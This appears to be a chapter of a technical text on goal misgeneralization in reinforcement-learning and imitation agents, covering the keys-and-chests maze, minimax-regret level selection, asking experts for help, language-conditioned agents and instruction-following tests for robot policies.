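The choice of shapes also matters. The diamond is the closest match to the gem among these objects, but its shape had a weaker effect than the colour red. If Brown and Young had trained only the agent that sought red diamonds, they would have reported that colour outweighs shape.

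## Keys and chests, and how often training must separate two goals

The agents that chose between colours and shapes had trained on objects in which the two features always occurred together. Langosco and colleagues also built a game with two separate objects, where one is only a means to the other. They adapted Heist into a maze of keys and chests, as Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019. An agent picks up a key by walking over it, and the game shows the agent's inventory of keys in the top right corner of the screen. When the agent reaches a chest with a key, it opens the chest, uses up the key and gets a reward. Keys give no reward by themselves. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

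Half the keys in a test maze are useless because there are no chests left for them to open. The agent still routinely went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory, leaving a chest closed. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They don't give a rate for either behaviour. They report that the agent earned much less reward in the test mazes than in training, but reward also depends on how many chests can be opened in each kind of maze.

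### How a means becomes something the agent seeks

In the training mazes, every key was worth collecting. Suppose a maze has $k$ keys and $2k$ chests, and the agent has collected $n$ keys and opened $m$ chests. Another key is useful if the agent holds fewer keys than there are closed chests:

$$n-m<2k-m$$

This simplifies to $n<2k$, which always holds in training because there are only $k$ keys. Going for a key was therefore never a mistake in training, and the agent did not need to compare the number of keys with the number of chests. In a test maze with $2c$ keys and $c$ chests, the condition becomes $n<c$, which fails once the agent has collected half the keys.

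PPO can also strengthen the habit of picking up keys before any reward arrives. Suppose the critic predicts 2 points just before the agent picks up a key and 2.6 just after, because the agent can now open a chest. With a discount of 0.999, the surprise is 0 + 0.999 × 2.6 − 2, or about 0.6. This positive surprise makes the step onto the key more likely, so a key can act like a small reward even though picking it up earned nothing.

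Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to seek keys because it collects keys more often than it opens chests. This difference is larger early in training, when the agent picks up any key it stumbles on but can open a chest only if it has already found a key. The difference nearly disappears once the agent is competent, because it then opens about one chest for every key it collects in training.

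In CoinRun and the cheese maze, an agent could ignore the intended goal completely and still earn the full reward in training, but in the keys-and-chests task an agent that ignored chests would have earned nothing. The agent had to visit both kinds of object, and even one that sought only chests would have collected keys on the way. Training did not determine how much the agent would value a key when there was no chest to open with it.

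### An agent that never learned to stop

The agent may instead have sought chests all along, as intended, but treated every key as a step towards a chest and never learned when to stop collecting keys. It had never encountered a useless key, much as the CoinRun actor had never had a chance to run too far.

The order in which the agent visited things is some evidence against this. An agent that seeks chests and already holds a key has a reason to open a chest soon, because discounting makes an early reward worth more than a late one. But opening a chest 100 steps later reduces its value by only about 10 per cent, so training put little pressure on the order. A cleaner test would start the agent in the middle of a corridor with one key in its inventory, a chest at one end and a second key at the other. An agent that seeks chests should go to the chest first, even if it wrongly expects the second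 key to be useful.

The agent's movement towards the inventory is hard to explain as pursuit of either keys or chests, because it gains neither by walking towards a picture of a key it already has. The network may respond to the image of a key wherever it appears on the screen. Chests were plentiful in training, so the agent probably used its keys quickly and seldom had a full inventory on display. This behaviour looks more like a capability failure than the pursuit of a proxy.

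The example also shows a gap in the definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires low reward in the new setting. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not low reward. This hardly matters in CoinRun, where an agent that misses the coin gets zero reward. But an agent that collects every key and then opens every chest still gets most of the available reward, so whether it has failed depends on the threshold for low reward.

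### Distinguishing levels and regret

On both readings, the agent behaves this way because its training included no mazes with surplus keys. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied how common levels that separate two goals must be in training, and whether a training algorithm can find such levels when they are rare and use them more often.

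Their analysis compares two reward functions, $R$ for the intended goal and $\tilde R$ for the proxy. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\ell$ is the discounted reward it collects there on average:

$$V^R(\pi;\ell)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that level:

$$G^R(\pi;\ell)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\ell)-V^R(\pi;\ell)$$

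Suppose reaching the cheese earns 1 point and the cheese is 20 steps away. The best possible return is $0.999^{19}$, or about 0.98. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets 0, so its regret is about 0.98. If walls cut off the cheese, no mouse can earn anything, so every policy has a regret of 0.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy has a regret greater than $C$ under the intended goal. The definition requires only one such policy because policies that are all optimal for the proxy can still behave differently. For example, if the proxy is reaching the corner, one optimal policy might stay there, while another might wander off afterwards and reach the cheese by chance.

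Let $\Lambda_{\text{train}}$ be the mix of levels in training, with a share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels, and let $\Lambda_{\text{new}}$ be the mix the agent encounters later, with a larger share $\beta$. The other levels in each mix are non-distinguishing. Writing a mix in place of $\ell$ means averaging over its levels.

#### Why a high average isn't enough

Ordinary training aims for a high average return on a fixed mix of levels, and in practice it stops somewhere short of the maximum. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training may end with any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. By the first theorem, if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, the policies it may end with include one that is optimal for the proxy on the new levels and satisfies

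$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}})-\varepsilon$$

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{new}})\ <\ \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{new}})-\beta C$$

The proof uses a mouse that pursues the corner on every level. It loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If 1 per cent of the training levels are distinguishing, it loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best average could still produce this mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in every new maze, and the mouse loses more than 0.9 in each by going to the corner, its average loss in the new mazes is more than 0.9.

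#### Why a low worst case is enough

The alternative is to train for a small regret on whichever mix of levels is worst for the policy. One can picture an adversary that looks at the current policy and chooses the levels with the highest regret. This objective is called minimax expected regret. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret everywhere, so coming within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum means having a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix. The second theorem then gives

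$$\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)\le\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{new}})\ge\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{new}})-\varepsilon$$

In the example, the adversary would choose only the 1 per cent of levels on which the corner-seeking mouse does badly. If the mouse earns nothing on those levels and could have earned 0.98, its regret rises from about 0.01 to 0.98. That is far above 0.02, so training can't stop with this policy.

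Neither theorem predicts what a real network will learn. The first shows only that there is a policy ordinary training cannot rule out, and leaves open whether training would find it. The second nearly restates its assumption, since a policy with low regret on every possible mix must have low regret on the new one. Its practical value depends on whether an algorithm can find such a policy.

The guarantee is also weaker when the agent sees only part of the level. Two levels may then look identical but require different moves, so every policy has some regret on at least one of them. The adversary can keep choosing such levels, and training then does not push the agent to reduce its regret on other levels once that regret is below the unavoidable amount. CoinRun's scrolling view, which often hides the coin, could create this problem.

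### How common distinguishing levels had to be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three games on a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. They trained agents by PPO for 200 million steps, or 400 million for keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 per cent, and also ran baselines at 0 and 100 per cent. They measured the agents' average return on 256 distinguishing levels.

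| Game | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents from ordinary training did worse on the distinguishing levels. Each training batch contained 256 mazes, so 10 per cent is about 26 mazes and 1 per cent is two or three. In CoinRun, moving the coin in only 2 per cent of levels made goal misgeneralization much rarer.

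To check that the low returns came from pursuing the proxy, the researchers also measured how often each agent achieved the proxy goal. As the true return fell, the agents reached the corner or the dish more often. In the third game, the researchers counted the keys in the agent's inventory. An agent that carries more than three keys in a maze with three chests has collected more than it needs, but the count doesn't show whether the agent prefers keys or never learned to stop collecting them.

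One baseline is more informative about the rival reading. Agents trained only on mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests did well on those mazes but worse on mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests. They seem to have learned a way of playing that suited the ratio of keys to chests in their training mazes, since an agent that had learned the general rule for when a key is useful should have done well on both kinds of maze.

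The thresholds also depend on choices the researchers made. In cheese on a dish, touching either object ends the episode, and the game would be symmetric between them if the agent received equally strong signals for both. The researchers favoured the proxy by showing the dish's position in six of the agent's input grids and the cheese's in only one. When they showed the dish in a single grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Showing the dish in more grids made training much more likely to fail. The 1 per cent threshold therefore applies to a version with an unusually conspicuous proxy, and the threshold for the same pair of goals can be lower.

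Longer training helped a little. In cheese on a dish, when 0.1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, ordinarily trained agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem if longer training brings the policy closer to the best average and so makes $\varepsilon$ smaller. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

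### Choosing levels by regret

The regret-based methods keep a store of 4,096 levels. The simpler one, a form of prioritized level replay, alternates between generating new levels and training the agent on stored ones. It estimates the agent's regret on each new level, stores the levels with the highest estimates, and updates those estimates as the agent trains on them. A second method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square, and keeps the results if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits never moved the cheese or changed the number of keys, so ACCEL could make many variants of a distinguishing level but couldn't turn an ordinary level into one.

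Both methods require a value for the best possible return on a level. The researchers tried a practical estimate, the highest return any version of the agent had achieved on that level so far, and an exact calculation, which they call an oracle. For the cheese games, the oracle finds the shortest path. For keys and chests, it checks 21,600 orders of collecting three keys and opening three chests, which is feasible in a small maze but would not be in most real tasks.

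In nearly every case, the algorithms played distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the original mix. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. ACCEL with the oracle did well in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tested, down to one level in 100,000, or about one level in every 390 batches of new levels. But when the researchers moved the cheese to every open square of a single maze, some agents trained with regret-based methods still failed to get it in some squares.

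With no distinguishing levels in the original mix, the methods had nothing to amplify and the agents pursued the proxy. When the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese or change the number of keys and chests, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization even when the original mix contained none. That result still depends on a person deciding that the edits may change the cheese's position.

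#### Where estimated regret went wrong

In keys and chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. The researchers attribute this to the estimate. In a maze with only three chests, an agent that keeps collecting keys rarely gets a high return by chance, so the algorithm has no record of how well an agent could do there.

Suppose an agent could open three chests in such a maze, but it has never opened more than one and still opens one each time. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 2 and its estimated regret is 0. Because the estimate is based on the agent's own best performance, it can miss a mistake that the agent makes every time. In a maze with many chests, the same agent may open two on average and have opened three once, which gives an estimated regret of 1. The algorithm will then prefer this second maze, which teaches the agent nothing about surplus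 keys. This problem probably hurt ACCEL more than simple replay because ACCEL's edits produced more levels of the wrong kind.

Replacing regret with a simpler measure of difficulty did not work either. The researchers had the adversary choose the levels with the lowest return. For most of the training mixes, about 80 per cent of the levels it stored with cheese in the corner were mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese. Only about 18 per cent of ordinary generated mazes are impossible in this way. The agents then learned too little to do well even on ordinary levels. Regret avoids the problem because it is zero on an impossible level.

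The regret-based methods took longer to run than ordinary training because they played additional levels to estimate regret. On one graphics processor, a run took about 80 minutes with the regret-based methods and 40 with ordinary training. For keys and chests, the times were about 110 and 60 minutes. The number of steps used to update the agent was the same.

#### Assumptions about levels and rewards

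The method requires that levels distinguishing the proxy from the intended goal be available for training, whether they come from the generator or from edits. No one has to know the proxy in advance or label those levels.

The reward must also be correct on those levels. This is easy in a maze, where the same rule rewards the agent for reaching the cheese wherever it is. In a practical task, designers may never have considered the unusual situations that an adversary selects, so their reward may be wrong there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare situations. Without such a change, an adversary would train the agent most on the levels where it scores badly, including those where the score is low because the reward is wrong.

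### Asking an expert

If no levels that distinguish the two goals are available before the agent is in use, designers can supply the missing information by describing the task in words or by letting the agent ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh and colleagues tested asking for help in CoinRun, where the uncertain agent mostly asked too late, at the end wall.

Even so, over 1,000 test levels, the agent always collected more coins when it asked for help under uncertainty than when it never asked. It did considerably better still when it asked at random for the same share of steps. Random requests also came near the start and middle of the level, and the researchers suspect that this early guidance explains the difference.

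The benefit of asking therefore came largely from following a better player some of the time. There was much room for improvement, since networks trained on the test levels to decide when to call the expert did far better than random asking, and even better than the expert playing alone. This isn't a practical remedy, because anyone who can train on those levels could train the agent on them directly.

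Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the approach to 19 environments. Their agent can hand control to an expert and take it back, but it has to learn when to do so without access to the expert or the test levels. To choose a strategy in advance, they simulated this situation by training a weakened agent on a few levels and letting the fully trained agent act as its expert. They kept the strategy that worked best for this pair on the training tasks.

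Choosing strategies in this way worked well in most environments, but none of the 23 methods was best in more than 3 of the 19. Asking at random, at a rate chosen through the simulation, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained networks on the test tasks to decide when to hand over control. These networks did better in 15 of the 19 environments when they received the raw observation, not just the agent's internal activity or action probabilities. This fits the earlier CoinRun result, in which only the network that received the image responded to the coin.

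However, the larger study provides less evidence about goals than about skills. Its version of CoinRun makes the test levels harder than the training levels but keeps the coin at the right-hand end. An agent that asks for help there may need it to get past an obstacle, and the results can't show whether it would ask before running past a coin.

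## Goals given in words to agents in simulated rooms

Designers can also use words to tell an agent which goal they mean. In *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023) gave a CoinRun agent the sentence "The goal is to collect the coin." along with the picture it normally receives. Their agents learned by imitation, copying an expert player's moves and earning no reward of their own. In the expert's levels, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, an agent that received the sentence still often missed it.

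This agent used an encoder pretrained on other pictures and text, so the words may have carried some meaning from the start. But the sentence was the same on every training level, and a network could copy the expert equally well without using it. Training encourages the use of words only if different words call for different actions in the same scene. Suppose a room contains a pencil and a mug, and the agent is rewarded for finding whichever one the instruction names. If both instructions are equally common, an agent that always goes to the pencil succeeds only half the time.

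The policy now has the form $\pi(a\mid o,x)$, where $o$ is what the agent has observed and $x$ is the instruction. One network has to learn many goals, and the instruction selects among them. Training still determines which feature of the scene the agent associates with each word. If every mug in training is red, the agent may learn to go to anything red when it receives the word "mug".

### Familiar words in new combinations

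An agent could also learn each instruction as a single unit, without learning what the individual words mean. To rule this out, researchers test systematic generalization, the ability to handle familiar words in combinations that never occurred in training. For example, an agent that has learned to lift pencils and to put mugs on a bed should also be able to lift a mug and put a pencil on the bed, if it has learned what each word contributes. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the standard human example, that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John".

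*Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017) describes an agent that started with very little prior knowledge, earned reward for carrying out written instructions, and could follow some entirely new instructions. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues then asked what makes such generalization more or less likely.

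The agent is simple. A convolutional network with three layers processes the image, and an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence while updating a running memory, processes the instruction word by word. The two results are combined and passed to a second LSTM, which lets the agent remember earlier moments of the episode. An actor and a critic compute their outputs from this memory. All the parameters start out random, so "helicopter" is at first an arbitrary symbol, and the agent learns its meaning only from rewards. The agent was trained with IMPALA, the method whose Pong agents hardly depended on the opponent's paddle.

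The agent stands in a simulated 3D room, sees it in the first person and has 26 actions for moving, looking around and handling objects. In the lifting experiment, each room held two objects, and choosing the wrong one ended the episode without reward. To "find" an object, the agent had to come within two metres of it and keep looking at it. To "lift" it, the agent had to hold it more than half a metre up for two seconds. Hill and colleagues trained the agent to find 43 kinds of object but to lift only 31 of them. When they then told it to lift the other 12, mostly vehicles, it did so with near-perfect accuracy.

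In a variant, the agent learned to lift every object, but only from instructions that gave a colour, such as "lift a green object". It also learned to find objects by colour or by name. It was again nearly perfect when an instruction to lift used the object's name. Only the wording was new in this test, whereas in the original version the agent had never lifted the tested object during training.

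In the "put" task, the room held a bed, a tray and three smaller objects. The agent learned to lift about 30 kinds of object and to put about 20 of them on the bed or the tray. It then put the remaining ten in the right place more than 90 per cent of the time. Picking one of the three objects at random would succeed at most a third of the time.

Hill and colleagues point out that these tests are easier for the agent in one respect. Lifting takes the same movements whatever the object's shape, so an agent can go to the named object and then perform the action. Putting is somewhat harder to split into these two steps, because a bulky object may hit the head of the bed. A verb like "open" would be a much harder test, because opening a jar takes different movements from opening a door.

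### Learning what "not" means

Hill and colleagues found one word, "not", that the agent failed to generalize in their standard set-up. They trained it on instructions such as "find a box" and "find not a box", again with two objects in the room. When the instruction was "find not a box", one object was a box and the agent earned reward for finding the other. The agent learned plain instructions for every object and negated instructions for only some of them. The test used negated instructions for eight of the remaining objects.

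| Objects trained with "not" | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with "not" and a new object |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

After training on six objects, the agent was more likely to go to the teddy than to the other object when told to find something that is not a teddy. Its success rate was therefore below the 0.50 expected from guessing.

This resembles goal misgeneralization. The agent navigated competently, but to the object that the noun names. The rule "go to what the noun names" is correct for every plain instruction, so only the negated training episodes distinguish it from the intended rule. With six objects, the agent can handle these episodes without learning what "not" means. Hill and colleagues suspect that it treats "not a comb" as a name for the other five objects in the training set. Learning such names would not teach the agent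 to avoid teddies, while the plain instructions have taught it to go to them when given the word "teddy".

With 100 objects, the agent would have to memorize 100 such groups, so a general rule becomes comparatively easier to learn. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 0.60 to 0.13. The number of words and the variety of objects increased together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Adding more kinds of distinguishing episode helped here, whereas in the CoinRun experiments the researchers raised the share of distinguishing levels.

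### The effect of the agent's viewpoint

Hill and colleagues also compared the putting task in 3D with a version on a flat grid of 9 by 9 squares, which the agent saw from above. In the grid, the agent lifted an object by moving onto its square and put it on the bed by moving to the bed. They reduced the 3D version to match, with ten objects in each world. The agent learned to lift all ten objects and to put three of them on the bed, and the test was to put the other seven on the bed.

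| World | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with the other seven objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, whole room in a fixed view | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Grid, 5-by-5 view centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 3D room in the first person | 0.99 | 0.63 |

Each figure is an average over five agents with different random starting parameters. Centring the view on the agent closed most of the gap between the grid and the 3D room, even though it made the training task harder.

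A centred 5-by-5 view also hides part of the room, which might force the agent to remember more and so learn more robustly. To test this, the researchers kept the view centred but enlarged it until the whole room was always visible. Accuracy was 0.64, so the benefit came from the centring. In a centred view, the agent always appears at the same place in the image, so an object two squares to its left always looks the same, wherever the agent is in the room.

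This fits the earlier suggestion that CoinRun's scrolling view helped agents learn to seek the coin wherever it was, while the maze's fixed view made the corner easy to find. CoinRun and the maze differ in many other ways, whereas Hill and colleagues changed only the viewpoint. But their task tested whether the agent could extend "put" to more objects, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

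The size of the effect is uncertain. With five agents in each condition, the difference between the fixed and the centred grid only just reached statistical significance. When agents in the grid failed, some put the wrong object on the bed. Others ran out of time without doing anything decisive, which looks more like a capability failure. The number of objects used in training may matter at least as much as the viewpoint. In the same kind of 3D room, accuracy was above 90 per cent after the agent had practised the putting task with about 20 objects and 63 per cent after practice with three, although the larger experiment also differed in other ways.

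In a further experiment, the agent trained on 96 of the 100 combinations of ten colours and ten shapes. The researchers held back the four that combine red or green with a hat or an ice lolly, so the agent had seen red things and hats, but never a red hat. Accuracy on the new combinations was 0.97 in a 3D room and 0.91 on a grid, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some training rooms held a second object of the right colour but the wrong shape, and others held one of the right shape but the wrong colour. An agent that used only colour or only shape would often have gone to the wrong object and lost its reward. The maze agents that chose between a yellow gem and a red line had trained with one object at a time, so using only colour or only shape had never lost them a reward. When training separates colour from shape, the same kinds of network can learn to use both.

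Hill and colleagues then recast this task as classification. A nearly identical network saw one still image of the two objects, together with the instruction, and answered "left" or "right". It scored 0.95 in training but only 0.80 on the new combinations, while the agent that could walk around scored 1.00 on both. They attribute the difference to the many views of each object that an agent collects as it moves, which work like extra training data. But the moving agent also learned from reward and could approach the objects before choosing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the views. Training the classifier on images taken along the agent's path would show how much their variety contributes.

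### Whether the words help

Language might teach an agent to divide the world into parts, because receiving "red" and "hat" as separate words is a strong hint that colour and shape are separate properties. To test this, Hill and colleagues designed a grid task that an agent can do with or without words. The grid held four objects of one type and four of another, and the types differed in either colour or shape. In each episode, one type was randomly chosen as correct. The agent earned 1 point for each correct object, and a wrong one ended the episode.

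One set of agents received the name of the correct type of object. The others had to guess, and could learn from the first reward which type to collect. For a fair comparison, the researchers counted only episodes in which the first object collected was correct. The agents without words did worse than the others on new combinations of colour and shape, but the gap was about as large in training, and it became negligible with longer training. Both kinds of agent did far better than chance.

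Words are therefore not necessary for this kind of generalization. However, the task without words is simpler in one way, because after a correct first choice the agent only has to collect whatever looks the same, which doesn't require treating colour and shape as separate properties. The experiment also includes no verbs, so it can't show whether language contributed to the results for "lift" and "put".

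### Colour words and shape words

The vocabulary an agent learns can affect which feature it attaches to a new word. Young children tend to assume that a new word refers to an object's shape rather than its colour or size, which psychologists call the shape bias. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) tested agents for this bias by adapting an experiment with infants. The new word could refer to either shape or colour, and the test measures how often the agent picks the object that matches in shape over the one that matches in colour.

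During training, a shape word could refer to an object of any colour, and a colour word could refer to an object of any shape. An agent that learned eight colour words and no shape words developed a strong colour bias. An agent that learned eight words of each kind also developed a colour bias. Its vocabulary was balanced, so the bias must have come from something else, such as how easily the network could detect each feature in these images.

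This result agrees with that for the image classifiers, which learned colour more easily than shape when both predicted the label. It differs from the result for Brown and Young's maze agents, which mostly followed shape without any words. It also shows a limit of instructions, since an agent may use the words "red" and "fork" correctly and still have a preference that determines what it does with a word it has not learned.

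### Commands in a grid

Results on the gSCAN benchmark were less favourable at first. gSCAN extends SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions and has to generalize from, say, "walk around left" to "walk around right". gSCAN sets the commands in a grid world, so the network also has to work out what the words refer to there (*Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding*, 2020). The network learns from correct action sequences, not from reward. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced gSCAN, calls systematic generalization a continuing challenge for AI systems.

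A year later, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, found that a general-purpose transformer did well on most parts of the benchmark and outperformed networks designed specially for such problems. Many of the remaining errors came from the structure of the commands and had little to do with the visual scene. The models also needed a surprising amount of data for such a narrow set of commands.

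Hill and colleagues suggested that earlier studies found poor generalization partly because they used abstract, simplified worlds. Qiu and colleagues solved most of the gSCAN benchmark by changing the network but not the simplified world, which qualifies that explanation. The two findings are compatible, since a richer environment and a better network can each make it easier to learn what a word contributes. Like the trouble with "not", the errors that remained on gSCAN had more to do with how words modify each other than with which object a noun names.

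### Using a sentence to prevent goal misgeneralization

In a 2023 master's thesis, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, Starace proposed words as a remedy for misgeneralization. A reward is a single number, so many different tasks can produce the same rewards, and a sentence can distinguish between them. The thesis puts this in terms of entropy, which measures how much information a message carries on average:

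$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of sending message $x$. Starace expected natural language to preserve more of the information in a designer's intention than a reward does. The thesis code, listed on Ecosyste.ms, includes a modified copy of *BabyAI* (2018), a grid world with an artificial language of instructions and a simulated human expert. Its demonstrations use commands such as "go to the key".

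The formula also explains why the sentence had so little effect in CoinRun. If the agent receives the same sentence in every episode, that sentence has probability 1 and its entropy is 0. The sentence therefore gives the network no information that could improve its imitation of the expert, however clearly it expresses the goal to a person. For instructions to help, either they must vary during training or the network must have learned beforehand what the words mean.

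Kim and colleagues took the second route with CLIP, a pair of networks trained on pictures and their captions. One converts a picture into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a text, and the two lists are similar if the text fits the picture. For each screen $o_t$ and instruction $x$, the researchers computed the similarity $r_t$ and added up its values from that step to the end of the episode:

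$$r_t=\cos\big(f(o_t),\,g(x)\big)\qquad R_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T}r_i$$

The agent learns to predict the expert's next move from the recent screens and $R_t$. It isn't trained to maximize $r_t$, even though $r_t$ is called a reward. In a new level, the agent starts with a target value for $R$ and subtracts each similarity as it goes. It therefore receives the instruction as a number that changes with what is on the screen, whereas the ordinary agent receives the same text at every step.

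With the original CLIP networks, the new agent scored 63 per cent on CoinRun levels with moved coins. The researchers then tuned CLIP on the expert's play so that the similarity would rise smoothly as the agent neared the goal and would not be affected by irrelevant changes, such as a new background. This raised the score to 72 per cent. All the test scores are percentages of the success rate of an expert trained on the test levels, and they include coins collected by luck. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, a script that always moved right got 55.5 per cent of moved coins. The two set-ups differ, but running right could still account for a large part of the 72 per cent.

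The score went up after the tuning, which suggests that CLIP kept its earlier link between the word "coin" and the look of a coin. The tuning could have lowered the score, because the coin and the end wall always appear together in the expert's play, so a similarity that rises towards the goal could just as well track the wall.

The researchers also returned to the choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. That test had no right answer without words, but here the agent trained on yellow lines with the instruction "Navigate a maze to collect the line", so the gem is wrong. The agent with the tuned CLIP scored 41 per cent. An agent that always reached one of the two objects, chosen at random, would succeed half the time, so this score is no evidence that the word "line" determined the choice. But the agent also reached only 64 per cent of the expert's success rate on its training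 mazes, and the score doesn't separate mazes where it chose the gem from mazes where it got lost.

Two other tests used new instructions.

| Test | Agent with text only | With CLIP similarity | With tuned CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun: "collect the blue gem", gem in a random place | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Maze: "collect the red diagonal line", with a yellow gem and a red straight line also present | 21% | 33% | 38% |

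The gap between the text-only agent and the other two is large compared with the variation across three training runs, but the gap between the tuned and untuned versions is not. In the maze, even the best agent did little better than the one-third success rate expected from choosing among three objects at random. The text-only agent's 64 per cent in CoinRun probably includes many gems that happened to lie in its path.

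To test how much CLIP's pretraining contributed, Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a smaller network that learned only from the expert's play. The CoinRun score fell from 72 to 62 per cent. In the two mazes with moved cheese or changed shapes, the score fell by less than 4 points, while performance on the training mazes dropped sharply, from 75 to 19 per cent in one of them. They conclude that pretraining is crucial. The maze results support this much more clearly for skill than for the choice of goal.

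Another test used a simulated robot arm that had to lift a red cup. In the demonstrations, the cup was always on one side of a line, and in the test it was on the other. Adding the tuned similarity raised success from 20 to 51 per cent, while the untuned version made little difference. The arm had never practised reaching there, so some of the failures may have been due to a lack of skill.

Instructions can also name some of an agent's possible goals and leave out others. Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied a simple environment of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* and found that agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, often for no apparent reason. They suggest that subtle features of the environment can act as unintended instructions. An example would be the maze agent whose choice between cheese and corner depended on distances.

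### Robots that may not need the instruction

Many robot controllers are now built on vision-language models, which are networks pretrained on large collections of pictures and text. These controllers, called vision-language-action policies, take a camera image and an instruction and produce movements. Pretraining should enable them to recognize a mug before they learn to pick one up. They learn to control the robot mostly by imitating demonstrations, which can leave the goal as ambiguous as reward does. If the scene alone predicts the demonstrator's movements, the policy can copy them without using the instruction.

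*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests such policies in simulation by changing one thing at a time: the camera angle, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the noise in the image or the layout of the objects. The table gives success rates for one such policy, OpenVLA-OFT, on four groups of tasks.

| Group of tasks | Instruction changed | All seven kinds of change |
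|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 80.5% | 84.0% |
| Object | 99.0% | 66.5% |
| Goal | 53.2% | 63.0% |
| Long | 87.0% | 66.4% |

A policy that ignored the instruction could still succeed if it could tell from the scene what to do, so a success rate of 99 per cent with a changed instruction does not establish that the policy understands different ways of asking for the same thing. The results for the Goal group suggest that the policy does rely on the scene. Tasks in this group share the same objects in the same arrangement, so the policy needs the instruction to tell them apart, and its success rate was only 53 per cent. A variant of the same policy shows a similar drop, to 47 per cent in the Goal group against 76 to 84 per cent in the others. The original OpenVLA shows no such drop, but it succeeded on only 15.6 per cent of the changed tasks overall, so its success rate had little room to fall.

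A researcher can test whether a policy follows its instruction by keeping the scene the same and asking for a different task that is also possible there. Rewording the instruction can't settle the question, because the correct behaviour stays the same. If a policy learned in one kitchen scene to put the bowl on the stove, the researcher would leave everything in place and ask for the bowl to be put on the plate. A policy that uses the words should change its movements, while one that relies on the scene should go to the stove again. This is the instruction-following version of moving the coin. It would also be useful to try an empty instruction, since a policy that still carries out the old task can't have needed the words.

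Scores with reworded instructions have since risen. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2 per cent with changed instructions and 87.8 per cent over all seven kinds of change, for a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will develop. This policy, too, learned from the benchmark's demonstrations. Its score shows that new wording seldom disrupts it, which is useful in a robot, but the same two explanations could account for it.

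*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces the problem to building large robot datasets from many smaller collections, each with little variety and very different from the others. Suppose one laboratory films only drawers, from the left, and another films only cups, from above. The camera angle then predicts the task, so a policy trained on both collections can rely on the angle instead of the instruction. Filming both tasks from both angles would prevent this, but if a third laboratory added more data with its own angle and task, the angle would still predict the task.

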